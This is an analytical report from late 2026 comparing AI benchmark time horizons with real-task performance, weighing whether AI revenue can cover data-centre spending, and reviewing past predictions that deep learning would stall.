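| Constant failure rate, 2-to-4-hour tasks | 1 hour 20 minutes | 2 hours 31 minutes | 7.6 months |
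| Constant failure rate, 4-to-8-hour tasks | 1 hour 55 minutes | 3 hours 44 minutes | 7.3 months |

If the failure rate were constant, the last two rows would show the same horizons. Success rates fell less as tasks got longer than that model predicts, so the logistic curve probably gives better estimates. By every method, horizons on OpenAI's own work were much shorter than the 27 hours METR measured in November, and they grew more slowly.

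### Naam's case against the charts

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people often share METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace many office workers. The writer Ramez Naam argues that the chart and the forecasts built on it greatly overstate what AI can do at work. He points out that benchmarks need tasks that a program can score, which favours tidy tasks over messy ones.

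Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at 80% success on real tasks at OpenAI and Google with those expected on METR's tasks, which he estimates from models' ECI scores. For comparable models, the expected horizon was 33 times the real-task horizon at OpenAI and 41 times that at Google. He also estimates that the frontier had reached an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours by September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies real-task horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

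One of the three objections Naam records is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure. His argument doesn't depend on the ECI, because METR's own results lead to a similar gap. METR measured a 50% horizon of 27 hours in November, which implies an 80% horizon of 4.9 to 8.7 hours, or 25 to 43 times 12 minutes. But the objection does weaken his larger ratios, because an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours two months earlier looks much too high.

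Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could explain some of the 133-fold and 177-fold gaps, which use the best models available, but not the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, which match the expected horizon to the models each company used. Naam has little data from Anthropic and criticises the company for publishing less than OpenAI. Anthropic does report that by August Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research, up from less than 1% six months before, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision, so the 26% can't be compared directly with OpenAI's success rates.

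The third objection, that some real tasks are impossible, is more damaging. A researcher might ask an agent to find the cause of a crash when the logs don't contain it. If 15% of tasks are impossible and the failure rate is otherwise constant, the chance of success becomes:

p = 0.85 × 2^(−t/H)

If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent with an H of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours instead of 8.7. Its 50% horizon would fall much less, from 27 hours to 21. If 20% of tasks were impossible, no agent could reach 80% success on tasks of any useful length.

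A comparison at 50% success is therefore fairer, and it gives a smaller gap. The October horizons in the table above, from 2.2 to 3.7 hours, are between a twelfth and a seventh of METR's 27 hours. Some of the remaining gap may come from how people estimate task lengths. METR's times are for skilled people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who knows the code and works three times as fast, adjusting for that would reduce a twelvefold gap to a fourfold one.

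Naam is right that a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean an employer can hand over 27-hour jobs. But his ratios probably overstate the difference in ability, because they use a success rate that a few impossible tasks can distort.

### Work that a program can't grade

Benchmarks with checkable answers suit reinforcement learning, so scores on them may improve faster than performance on work that needs judgement. METR's November update included some tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments.

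Newsroom America reports that METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. Still, the designs had improved. METR rated the newest models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". These ratings show that the models are improving but not how fast, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

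Even in programming, work that passes an automatic test may not be good enough to use. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links to a note concluding that software projects would not accept many of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench. Code can fix a fault but ignore the project's conventions or be hard to maintain.

OpenAI's researchers made similar complaints in interviews for the company's November report, criticising the agents' research judgement and "AI slop". They said people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for pretraining that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that human researchers would keep their advantage in ideas.

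### Do agents save people time?

A randomised trial can measure the value of AI without anyone deciding which outputs count as successes. In 2025, METR studied experienced open-source programmers working on their own tasks, and randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use it. METR's follow-up in February 2026 suggested that newer models made programmers materially faster, but METR no longer considers this kind of trial reliable.

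The trial can understate how much time AI saves, because some programmers refused to take part, or held back tasks, when they expected AI to make the work much faster. Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI cuts the total from ten hours to 7.5, a saving of 25%. If the programmer keeps three of the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the remaining seven hours fall to six, and the measured saving is 14%.

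Many programmers also run several agents at once. If three one-hour tasks each take 90 minutes but run side by side, every task looks 50% slower, although the programmer finishes all three in half the usual time. METR concludes that its raw data probably understated the true gain.

Another way to measure the value of agents is to ask what people would give up to keep them. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to frontier agents, though the question was hypothetical. If six people with agents are worth ten without them, each person is about 1.7 times as productive.

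Customers outside AI companies also use agents for longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest beyond its original audience of software developers. The share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. This measure counts requests, whether or not Codex completed them. Adoption was lower and more uneven outside OpenAI than inside it. Many of the researchers work for OpenAI.

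### Across the economy

If a model's success rate depended very strongly on task length, AI could go from failing at most of an occupation's tasks to completing most of them within a few years. On METR's logistic curve with a slope of 0.6, success on a given task rises from 10% to 90% as the time horizon doubles 7.3 times. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that takes 26 months.

MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) calls such sudden gains "crashing waves" and contrasts them with a "rising tide". The researchers examined thousands of real work tasks and found that AI was improving quickly but smoothly, with sudden jumps the exception. OpenAI's figures look more like a rising tide. In October, doubling the length of a task reduced success only from 46% to 35%. With a slope that shallow and a doubling time of five months, raising the success rate on a task from 10%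 to 90% would take about four years. Workers and employers would have more time to adapt, but an agent that succeeds at a task half the time would take longer to become dependable.

Freelance projects are a harder test because clients usually pay only for a complete product. In April 2026, MIT FutureTech cited findings that AI failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. If the chance of failure were the same in each hour of work, 5% success would mean that the typical project lasted 4.3 times the model's horizon, or 52 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 12-hour horizon in software. Many freelance jobs are shorter than that, so the agents probably also failed because the work differed from METR's software tasks.

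The April figure is too old to describe the models of December 2026, but repeating the test would help distinguish the two patterns. From 5% in April, success would rise to about 53% by December with a constant failure rate and a 3.6-month doubling time, but to about 10% with the shallower curve and slower growth seen at OpenAI.

### Is the gap growing?

The gap between tests and work, measured as a ratio of time horizons, seems to be growing. From March to October, horizons on OpenAI's tasks grew 1.9- to 2.6-fold. At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, horizons on METR's tasks would have grown 3.8-fold over the same period, so the ratio would have risen by about 50 to 100%. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than in the forecasts.

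The gap has changed less when measured in months. The October horizons on OpenAI's tasks match those the best models reached on METR's tasks between August and late 2025, a lag of about 12 to 14 months. In March the lag was 9 to 12 months. An increase of two or three months is small compared with the uncertainty in these estimates, which come from two dates, one company and a changing mix of tasks.

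Even so, agents completed twice as many of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October as in March. A growing ratio means that work is improving more slowly than test results, but both may still be improving rapidly. There is no comparable trend yet for work that depends on judgement, so the gap there could be growing much faster and no one could measure it.

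## Can revenue pay for the next round of spending?

AI revenue in autumn 2026 could not yet pay for $1 trillion of new equipment. It could catch up within a few years, but only if it grows much faster than spending. The shortfall depends on how long AI chips stay useful, what return investors demand and how much of their revenue AI companies can spend on compute.

### The break-even sum

The calculation needs four numbers: the capital expenditure K, the equipment's useful life in years n, the cost of capital r, and the share of revenue s that can go to compute. The cost of capital is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require. If the equipment earns the same amount every year:

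yearly payment = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

revenue needed = yearly payment / s

For example, recovering the purchase price of $1 trillion of equipment that lasts five years takes $200 billion a year. A 10% annual return to investors raises that to about $264 billion. If 60% of revenue can go to compute, AI companies need about $440 billion of revenue a year.

The 60% is close to what Anthropic spends. According to Sacra's company profile *Anthropic* (2026), the company spent 58% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. But part of that money pays for electricity, staff and the profits of the cloud companies that own the chips. If a quarter of the 60% went to these, only 45% of revenue would be left for the equipment, and the revenue needed would rise to $586 billion.

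In Stewart's October figures, annualised revenue is $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. The total, $105 billion, is about a quarter of the required $440 billion. The table shows how the required revenue changes with the life of the chips, and how long revenue would take to grow from $105 billion to that level.

| Useful life | Yearly payment | Revenue needed | Years if revenue grows 1.5-fold a year | Years if it doubles every year |
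|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $402 billion | $670 billion | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| 4 years | $315 billion | $526 billion | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 5 years | $264 billion | $440 billion | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 6 years | $230 billion | $383 billion | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 8 years | $187 billion | $312 billion | 2.7 | 1.6 |

The revenue needed depends more on the life of the chips than on the cost of capital. Raising the required return from 10% to 15% adds $57 billion, while shortening the chips' life from five years to three adds $230 billion.

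Chips may also earn less as they age. If better chips cut the earnings of old ones by a quarter every year, the equipment would have to earn $410 billion in its first year to pay for itself in five. In early 2026, however, a chip shortage pushed up rents for old chips.

The table is based on a single purchase of $1 trillion. If the biggest cloud companies keep raising their capital expenditure by about 70% a year, the revenue needed will rise as fast. Revenue that doubled every year would then take almost nine years to close a fourfold gap, and revenue that tripled every year would take two and a half years.

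### Which revenue counts

The $105 billion leaves out a lot of AI revenue. Google, Microsoft and Meta sell AI services too, and better recommendation systems bring in advertising money that no company reports separately. The six leading Chinese developers together earn about $11 billion a year. Amazon's cloud business took in $46 billion in the third quarter, but adding that to the total would count some money twice, because Anthropic is one of its customers.

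OpenAI and Anthropic also don't have to pay for all of the world's AI equipment, since they use at most about a fifth of it. Paying for a fifth of the $1 trillion of equipment would take $88 billion of revenue, less than they already have. Revenue from advertising, cloud services and smaller companies' products would have to cover the rest, and outsiders can hardly tell how much of that revenue comes from AI.

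Anthropic's revenue has grown since Stewart's figure. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, reports annualised revenue of about $81 billion at the end of October, roughly 14% more than a month earlier. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and monthly subscription fees by 12, so one busy month can raise the figure a lot. Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion. The company warns that growth will slow, perhaps sharply.

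### Profits, losses and commitments

Detailed accounts that Anthropic published before its initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026 show that the company was close to breaking even on its operations.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure, as a share of revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | 72% | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 48% | +$1.0 billion |
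| Third | $17.0 billion | 58% | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic returned to a loss for two main reasons, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. It spent $5.0 billion on compute rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts, and took $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Revenue growth also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, adds that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

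Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over nine months, although the company reported a net loss of $104 billion. About $94 billion of that loss is an accounting charge on convertible notes (loans that the holder can exchange for shares) and similar instruments. As the company became more valuable, so did the shares it had promised, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss.

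OpenAI was much further from breaking even in 2025. It had an operating loss of $20.9 billion, on revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which cites accounts that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. Nearly half of the costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. These figures are a year older than Anthropic's, so they don't show whether OpenAI has since narrowed the gap.

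Anthropic's larger risk is its spending commitments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026) puts the company's commitments for compute and infrastructure at $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due within 12 months. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that $451.6 billion falls due by the end of 2030. That leaves about $381 billion due between October 2027 and December 2030, or $117 billion a year.

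If 60% of revenue went to compute, Anthropic's revenue would have to average $195 billion a year over that period. It would reach that average if it grew just under 40% a year from $81 billion. Anthropic has grown far faster than that, but at the end of September its contracts guaranteed only $13.8 billion of future revenue.

Anthropic's available funds and credit could cover its commitments for a little over two years, even if none of its revenue went to compute. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its share of the IPO proceeds added about $79 billion.

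### Lenders and shareholders become cautious

Companies that can't pay for data centres out of profits must borrow or sell shares. Mills (2026), in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects*, says debt funds a third of AI capital expenditure, although this figure appears to rest on a Goldman Sachs forecast for 2027. Much of what companies have committed to pay doesn't appear as debt. The European Central Bank estimates that large technology companies had more than $4 trillion of commitments outside their balance sheets in the second quarter.

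Banks have been trying to reduce their exposure to data-centre debt since at least the summer. *AI基建债成了烫手山芋？*, a Chinese news report by 董, describes a $15 billion loan for a Texas data centre that Anthropic will lease. The banks, led by Morgan Stanley, planned to replace the loan with bonds as soon as the developer had drawn the money. Google backs the project only once the building is finished, so until then bondholders would bear the risk of delays and cost overruns. Other banks had spent months trying to sell more than $50 billion of construction debt on data centres leased to Oracle.

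Lenders can pass loans on to the bond market only while bond investors want them. Mills reports that AI companies and their suppliers issued $113 billion of debt in June but only $23 billion in September. JPMorgan's chief executive said his bank was tightening credit, and about $18 billion of loans for an Oracle data centre campus had begun to look distressed. Yields on the debt of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, rose above 15%. At that cost of capital, the $1 trillion of equipment in the illustration would need about $497 billion of revenue a year instead of $440 billion.

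Share prices fell as well. The Nasdaq Composite, an American index with many technology companies, lost 5.5% on 5 November and closed about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). The Nasdaq fell again on 4 December to 24,187, slightly below its level a month earlier, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026).

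Investors were still willing to buy shares in a leading developer. Anthropic's IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The main American indexes hit seven-month lows on the same day, partly because of worries about AI (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). But Nvidia, Google, Broadcom and four other technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares, and several of them are suppliers that will get some of that money back when Anthropic buys their chips and cloud services.

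Bank of America's survey of fund managers in November also showed falling confidence. Managers who held more technology stock than their benchmark outnumbered those who held less by 12 percentage points, down from 37 in October. *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that 52% expected at least one of the largest cloud companies to announce a cut in capital expenditure within six months. Only 16% wanted companies to invest more, and 38% named the largest cloud companies' bonds as the most likely source of a credit crisis.

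In the same survey, a record 38% of respondents said companies were investing too much, according to 东方财富网's *美银基金经理调查* (2026). Коммерсантъ's *Bank of America* (2026) adds that 34% named an AI bubble as the biggest risk to the world economy, up from 23% a month earlier. These are opinions about spending, not decisions to cut it. Even if one company did reduce its budget, total spending could keep rising.

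### Zitron's argument

In *AI Is Slowing Down*, Zitron (2026) argues that the industry needs at least $3 trillion of revenue by the end of 2030 to survive. He starts with 190 gigawatts of planned data centres and a cost of $80 billion to $100 billion per gigawatt, a figure from Nvidia's chief executive. He puts the total cost at $9.5 trillion to $15 trillion, but his inputs give $15.2 trillion to $19 trillion, so the burden would be heavier than he says.

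Zitron's argument about financing is stronger. Nvidia sells mostly to a few very large customers, those customers increasingly depend on debt, and lenders depend on AI developers that have never earned as much as they have promised to pay. Trouble at any of these companies can spread to the others. Zitron estimated in June that data centres were raising barely $250 billion of debt a year and would need $500 billion to $1 trillion. He also cites the economist Paul Kedrosky, who sees share sales by large cloud companies as a sign that debt is becoming harder to get. Google had just sold $85 billion of shares.

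Later figures partly support him. AI-related debt issued in June came to $113 billion, an annual rate of more than $1.3 trillion, so the market could briefly supply the sums he mentions. By September, the annual rate had fallen below $280 billion. The two figures may not cover the same debt, but that would not explain such a large fall.

The $3 trillion figure is weak because developers can cancel planned data centres. If they cancel half of the 190 gigawatts, the revenue requirement also falls by about half. Investors in the cancelled projects would lose some money, but far less than if they had built the data centres and found no customers.

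The research firm Gartner makes a similar case without counting every plan. Mills reports its forecast that AI providers will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn at most $3.6 trillion in related revenue over that time. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because equipment bought in 2029 or 2030 will earn most of its revenue later. If companies spent evenly over five years on equipment that lasts five years, about half of its value, or $3.5 trillion, would be used up by the end of that period. But 60% of the revenue is $2.2 trillion, so the companies would fall more than a third short of covering that amount, even before any return to investors.

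Slow adoption could prolong the gap between revenue and spending. Ioannis Antonoglou, a co-founder of the developer Reflection AI, thinks businesses may need one or two decades to redesign their work around AI. Chips that last five years would wear out long before then.

### Epoch AI's case for spending more

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* notes that the world's workers earn more than $60 trillion a year. It argues that if AI could replace human labour effectively, spending trillions of dollars to capture a fraction of that income would be worthwhile. If AI work were priced at a fifth of human work, AI would bring in $440 billion by doing work that people would be paid $2.2 trillion to do, which is less than 4% of what the world's workers earn in a year.

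*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) is Epoch AI's model of how much an economy should invest if AI can eventually automate most work. It divides the economy into many tasks. AI becomes able to do a task once training compute, adjusted for better algorithms, passes that task's threshold. Inference compute then determines how much of the task AI can do. Tasks that still need people hold back the rest of the economy, so automation has a limited effect when it covers a few tasks and a very large one when it covers nearly all of them.

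The model then calculates how to split each year's output between consumption, ordinary machines and buildings, and AI. The best split gives people the most benefit from consumption over time, with later years counting for less. Expanding very quickly costs extra, since chip factories and construction firms take time to grow. Under many assumptions, the best split involves spending much more on AI than companies do now, because automating most work a few years earlier would be worth a large part of the world's output.

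GATE counts every benefit to the economy, whoever receives it, while the break-even sum depends on what customers pay AI companies. If AI did a task worth $100 and competition pushed the price down to $2, the customer would gain $98 and the developer might not recover its costs. Since the price of a given level of performance has been falling several-fold a year, this could happen often. High spending could therefore benefit society and still cause many investors heavy losses.

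The result also depends on the thresholds, which nobody can observe in advance. If the last tasks need a thousand times more compute than the model assumes, the large returns come much later and early spending is harder to justify. Antonoglou's point about slow adoption also applies, since AI earns nothing from a task it can do until a business uses it for that task.

### Spending and the size of the economy

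Even a very profitable industry can't outgrow the rest of the economy for long. Axios expected the largest cloud companies to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026, which is about 0.6% of the roughly $120 trillion of goods and services the world produces each year. If that spending grew 70% a year and the economy grew 5%, it would pass 5% of world output in about four and a half years and 100% in less than eleven.

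The limit would come well before that. Households, companies and governments together save about a quarter of what the world produces, which also has to pay for housing, roads and factories. Spending 5% of output on AI would take about a fifth of the world's savings.

AI could raise the limit by making the economy grow faster. Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility, with higher output paying for more compute and data. They also warn that a shortage of capital or slow growth in the wider economy could hold compute back. AI spending can keep growing 70% a year indefinitely only if the economy eventually grows that fast too. If it doesn't, growth in spending must slow during the 2030s at the latest, even if every investor makes a profit.

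### What happens to capability if investors lose money

Past busts in railways and telecoms suggest that much of the equipment survives, while new construction falls sharply. British railway shares peaked in 1845 and lost more than half their value by 1850. Over roughly the same years, the network grew from about 2,000 miles to about 6,000. Yearly investment kept rising until 1847 because companies had already started many of the lines, but by the early 1850s it was less than a third of its peak.

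In the late 1990s, American telecoms companies laid far more optical fibre than their customers could use. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002, and the industry cut capital spending by about half within a few years. The fibre stayed in the ground, internet traffic kept growing, and new owners bought networks for a small fraction of what they had cost to build.

If lenders seized the $1 trillion of equipment in the illustration while it was nearly new and sold it for $400 billion, the buyer would need $176 billion of revenue a year to break even, instead of $440 billion. The original investors would have lost $600 billion, but the chips could keep running. The new owner would have a reason to switch them off only if they brought in less revenue than electricity and staff cost.

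However, an AI chip may be worth replacing after five years, while railway track and fibre cables can be useful for decades. A bust that stopped purchases for five years would leave the world with mostly obsolete chips, though buildings and grid connections would stay valuable for longer. A shorter bust would do less damage, because if additions keep growing at their recent rate, about 60% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026 will be less than a year old.

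If companies added half as much computing power in 2027 as in 2026, the world's capacity would still grow by about 31%, instead of 2.6-fold. By a rough estimate from the model by Whitfill and colleagues, capability would grow far more slowly but would not stall. If a developer's compute grew 31% a year instead of fourfold, the time horizon would double about every three years instead of every 6.8 months.

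The leading developers might slow down less than that. They could rent chips cheaply from bankrupt competitors, and Google could keep paying for research from its advertising profits. But a developer that relied on new investment might have to use more of its chips for paying customers and train fewer large models.

Long lead times would also delay the effect, because companies usually finish data centres that are nearly complete. If they cut their orders in early 2027, the supply of new computing power might not fall until 2028 or 2029, and the effect on models trained with it would come later still.

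## How have past predictions of a stall fared?

The best-known predictions that AI capability would stall have so far been wrong or too vague to test. Predictions about inputs have been more accurate. In 2022, for example, two researchers correctly forecast that training compute would soon grow more slowly, but capability kept rising. Optimists have also made large mistakes, especially about radiologists and driverless cars.

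Some critics have claimed in a single article both that deep learning is about to stop improving and that it cannot produce general intelligence on its own. These two claims should be judged separately.

### Marcus's ten limits

In *Deep Learning* (2018), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". He listed ten limits, including its need for huge numbers of examples, its poor handling of unfamiliar situations and its inability to tell causes from correlations. He traced many of these limits to one weakness, which was that neural networks can fill in the gaps between examples they have seen but fail outside that range. In the 1990s he had trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even ones. The networks copied some new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one, turning 15 into 14, for example. Even numbers end in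 0 in binary, so the networks had never learned to produce a final 1.

Marcus gave no date or measure of progress for his wall, so we can't test whether the stall he predicted has happened. But he did name problems he thought deep learning could do little to solve, including common-sense questions such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Chatbots built on deep learning now answer such questions easily. In *Deep Learning* he also discussed a proposal to train networks to predict the next frame of a video, which needs no human labels. He thought this useful but did not expect it to solve the problems he had listed. Chatbots learned much of their common sense through pretraining, which applies the same idea to text.

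Marcus was therefore wrong about these problems. His main conclusion, that deep learning must be supplemented with other techniques to reach general intelligence, has no deadline and remains open.

### The most a company could afford

In July 2019, Jerome Pesenti, then Facebook's head of AI, warned that the field depended too heavily on compute. According to VentureBeat (2019), he thought big companies were already reaching the limit of the compute they could afford for a single experiment.

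His concern was reasonable, because the compute used for leading systems had been growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, an experiment that cost $1 million would cost $1 billion three years later, unless computing became cheaper. But companies could afford far more than he thought. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) puts the cost of training GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model of 2020, at about $4.6 million. *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023) cites OpenAI's figure of $100 million for GPT-4. By July 2025, xAI had used about 1,600 times as much compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI had for GPT-3.

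Pesenti was wrong because what a company can afford depends on what it expects to earn. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026.

### The price of a lower error rate

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, wrote that progress along current lines was "rapidly becoming economically, technically, and environmentally unsustainable". They analysed 1,058 papers and compared models' error rates with the compute behind them. For ImageNet, a test of labelling photographs, they fitted a power law:

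compute ∝ (1 / error rate)^α

Their two ways of measuring compute gave values of about 9 and 14 for α, so halving the error rate would take between 2⁹ ≈ 500 and 2¹⁴ ≈ 16,000 times as much compute. In theory, α could be as low as 4, which would make the factor 16. An exponential curve fitted the data about as well as the power law, so they made forecasts with both.

| Test | Best error in 2020 | Target | Training cost, power law | Training cost, exponential |
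|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 11.5% | 5% | $10¹¹ ($100 billion) | $10¹⁹ |
| ImageNet | 11.5% | 1% | $10²⁰ | $10¹¹² |
| SQuAD (questions about a text) | 4.6% | 2% | $10⁷ ($10 million) | $10¹⁵ |
| English–French translation | 54.4% | 30% | $10¹⁵ | $10²² |

The data barely constrained these forecasts. Two curves that fit the data almost equally well give estimates of the cost of reaching a 1% error rate on ImageNet that differ by a factor of 10⁹². Thompson and colleagues wrote that deep learning could not reach the targets on current trends, yet their power law implied that reaching the SQuAD target would cost a tenth of what GPT-4 later cost.

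The group added a date in a 2021 magazine article, *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, subtitled "The cost of improvement is becoming unsustainable". A chart projected that the ImageNet error would fall to 5% in 2025. The group warned that training a model that accurate would cost $100 billion and produce as much carbon as New York City does in a month.

Nobody spent $100 billion to test the prediction. By 2022 the best model, Google's CoCa, had an error of about 9%, and 5% still appears to be out of reach, partly because some of the test's labels are wrong. But the estimated price was probably much too high, since it assumed the hardware of the time and no improvement in methods. Thompson and colleagues estimated that three years of better methods improved results as much as a tenfold increase in compute. If training compute also grew fourfold a year, the two together would provide the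 100,000-fold increase they thought necessary in a little over five years, by late 2025.

They doubted that better methods would help record-setting models as much as ordinary ones, but the next record suggested otherwise. NoisyStudent, the best ImageNet model in their 2020 study, had trained on about 1,000 of Google's TPU chips for six days. In January 2022, Lohn and Musser reported that the best image classifier had trained on 512 TPUs for two days. Even if the newer chips were twice as fast, that model used about a third as much compute as NoisyStudent.

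By 2024 the group's figures had changed. Gabriel Manso, a member, now linked New York's monthly emissions to an error of 3%, according to the Computing Community Consortium (2024). The 2020 curves imply that reaching 3% would take 100 to 1,300 times as much compute as reaching 5%.

In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues traced the emissions forecast to faulty estimates in another study. They calculated that, over four years, better models, chips and data centres had cut the energy needed to train one kind of language model to the same quality by a factor of 83. They wrote that extrapolating from current conditions was "fraught with peril". They also made their own forecast, that emissions from training would fall by 2030 if the whole field adopted the best practices. That looks doubtful too, because OpenAI's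 compute needed almost ten times as much power in 2025 as in 2023.

Thompson and colleagues correctly predicted that continued progress would require much more efficient methods, and researchers found some. But they were wrong that computational limits would soon hold deep learning back. Grok 4 used about 5,000 times as much compute as the best ImageNet model of 2020.

### A correct forecast about compute

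Lohn and Musser worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They started from an OpenAI finding that the compute used for the largest models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. They calculated what the same growth would cost at the price of renting Google's chips.

On that trend, a single training run would cost $450 million at the end of 2021, about $13 billion by May 2023 (as much as the search for the Higgs boson), and more than annual US GDP by June 2026. Even if the amount of compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would still pass GDP by May 2027. Chips would also run out, because by the end of 2025 one model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break "within two to three years at the latest".

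The prediction that growth in training compute would slow was right, and the slowdown had probably already happened when the prediction was made. Epoch AI found in 2022 that training compute was doubling every six months. If the earlier, faster trend had continued, the largest training run in July 2025 would have used about 5 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 1,100 times as many as Grok 4 used.

Lohn and Musser's forecast was fairly safe, since nobody could spend a country's whole output on one model. It was about an input, and they wrote that "AI progress will not grind to a halt", though they expected developers to rely much less on sheer scale. They suggested that GPT-4, which came out 14 months after their forecast, had been slow to arrive because OpenAI was busy adapting GPT-3 for particular products.

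In December 2023, Lohn saw early signs that diminishing returns were reducing the drive for larger models. He noted that the gap between OpenAI's numbered models had grown from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. Another doubling would have put GPT-5 in September 2028, but OpenAI released it 877 days after GPT-4. Training compute is a better measure of scale than model names, because GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. Grok 4 used about 25 times as much as GPT-4, which came out 28 months earlier, so compute was still growing about fourfold a year. That growth had slowed since the 2010s, as Lohn said, but it didn't slow further.

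Lohn also used a curve published by OpenAI to project scores on a programming test. A model that cost $10 million to train would solve about 64% of the problems, a $100 million model 74% and a trillion-dollar model 91%. Lohn noted that the record was already 94.4%, because people had found better ways to use GPT-4, and concluded that ingenuity could achieve more than large investments.

### Marcus's second wall and his defence

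Marcus returned to the subject in March 2022 with *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus. He wrote that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns", citing research in which larger models improved little in truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He and a colleague had given GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. In the model's continuation, the person drinks the mixture and dies.

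Marcus wanted hybrid systems that combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, in which a program applies exact rules to variables, as in algebra. He was encouraged that a purely symbolic program had beaten the best deep-learning entry by three to one in a recent contest in the computer game NetHack. The game generates a new dungeon each time, so players can't memorise it.

The article was wrong about scaling. GPT-4 appeared a year later, and Marcus has since called it a huge advance. OpenAI's pretraining loss was still falling in 2026, faster than before.

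Marcus defends the article on other grounds. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (2024), he wrote that it had been about obstacles to general intelligence and why scaling would not be enough. He said he would change little apart from the examples and "slightly softening the title". In *Five ways in which the last 3 months* (2025), he argued that reasoning models had proved him right, because developers had needed a new technique to keep improving their models. He added that DeepSeek had trained R1 partly with a reward system based on fixed rules, which he counted as a symbolic component. He conceded that he had not foreseen how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing research reports, might work.

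The 2022 text supports part of this defence. Marcus wrote that larger models alone would not be enough, and that scaling laws were only observations that might stop holding. Developers did add reinforcement learning and tools, and Ivanov's estimate implies that about half of the recent progress among open-weight reasoning models came from outside pretraining. Tools fit Marcus's proposal especially well, because a model that writes a program, runs it and reads the result combines a neural network with exact rules.

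Reinforcement learning is much harder to count as outside help for deep learning in 2025. Fixed rules checked R1's answers during training, but the model that answers users is still a neural network. Marcus had also treated reinforcement learning as part of deep learning in 2018, when he criticised a system trained with it to play the game Breakout because it failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle.

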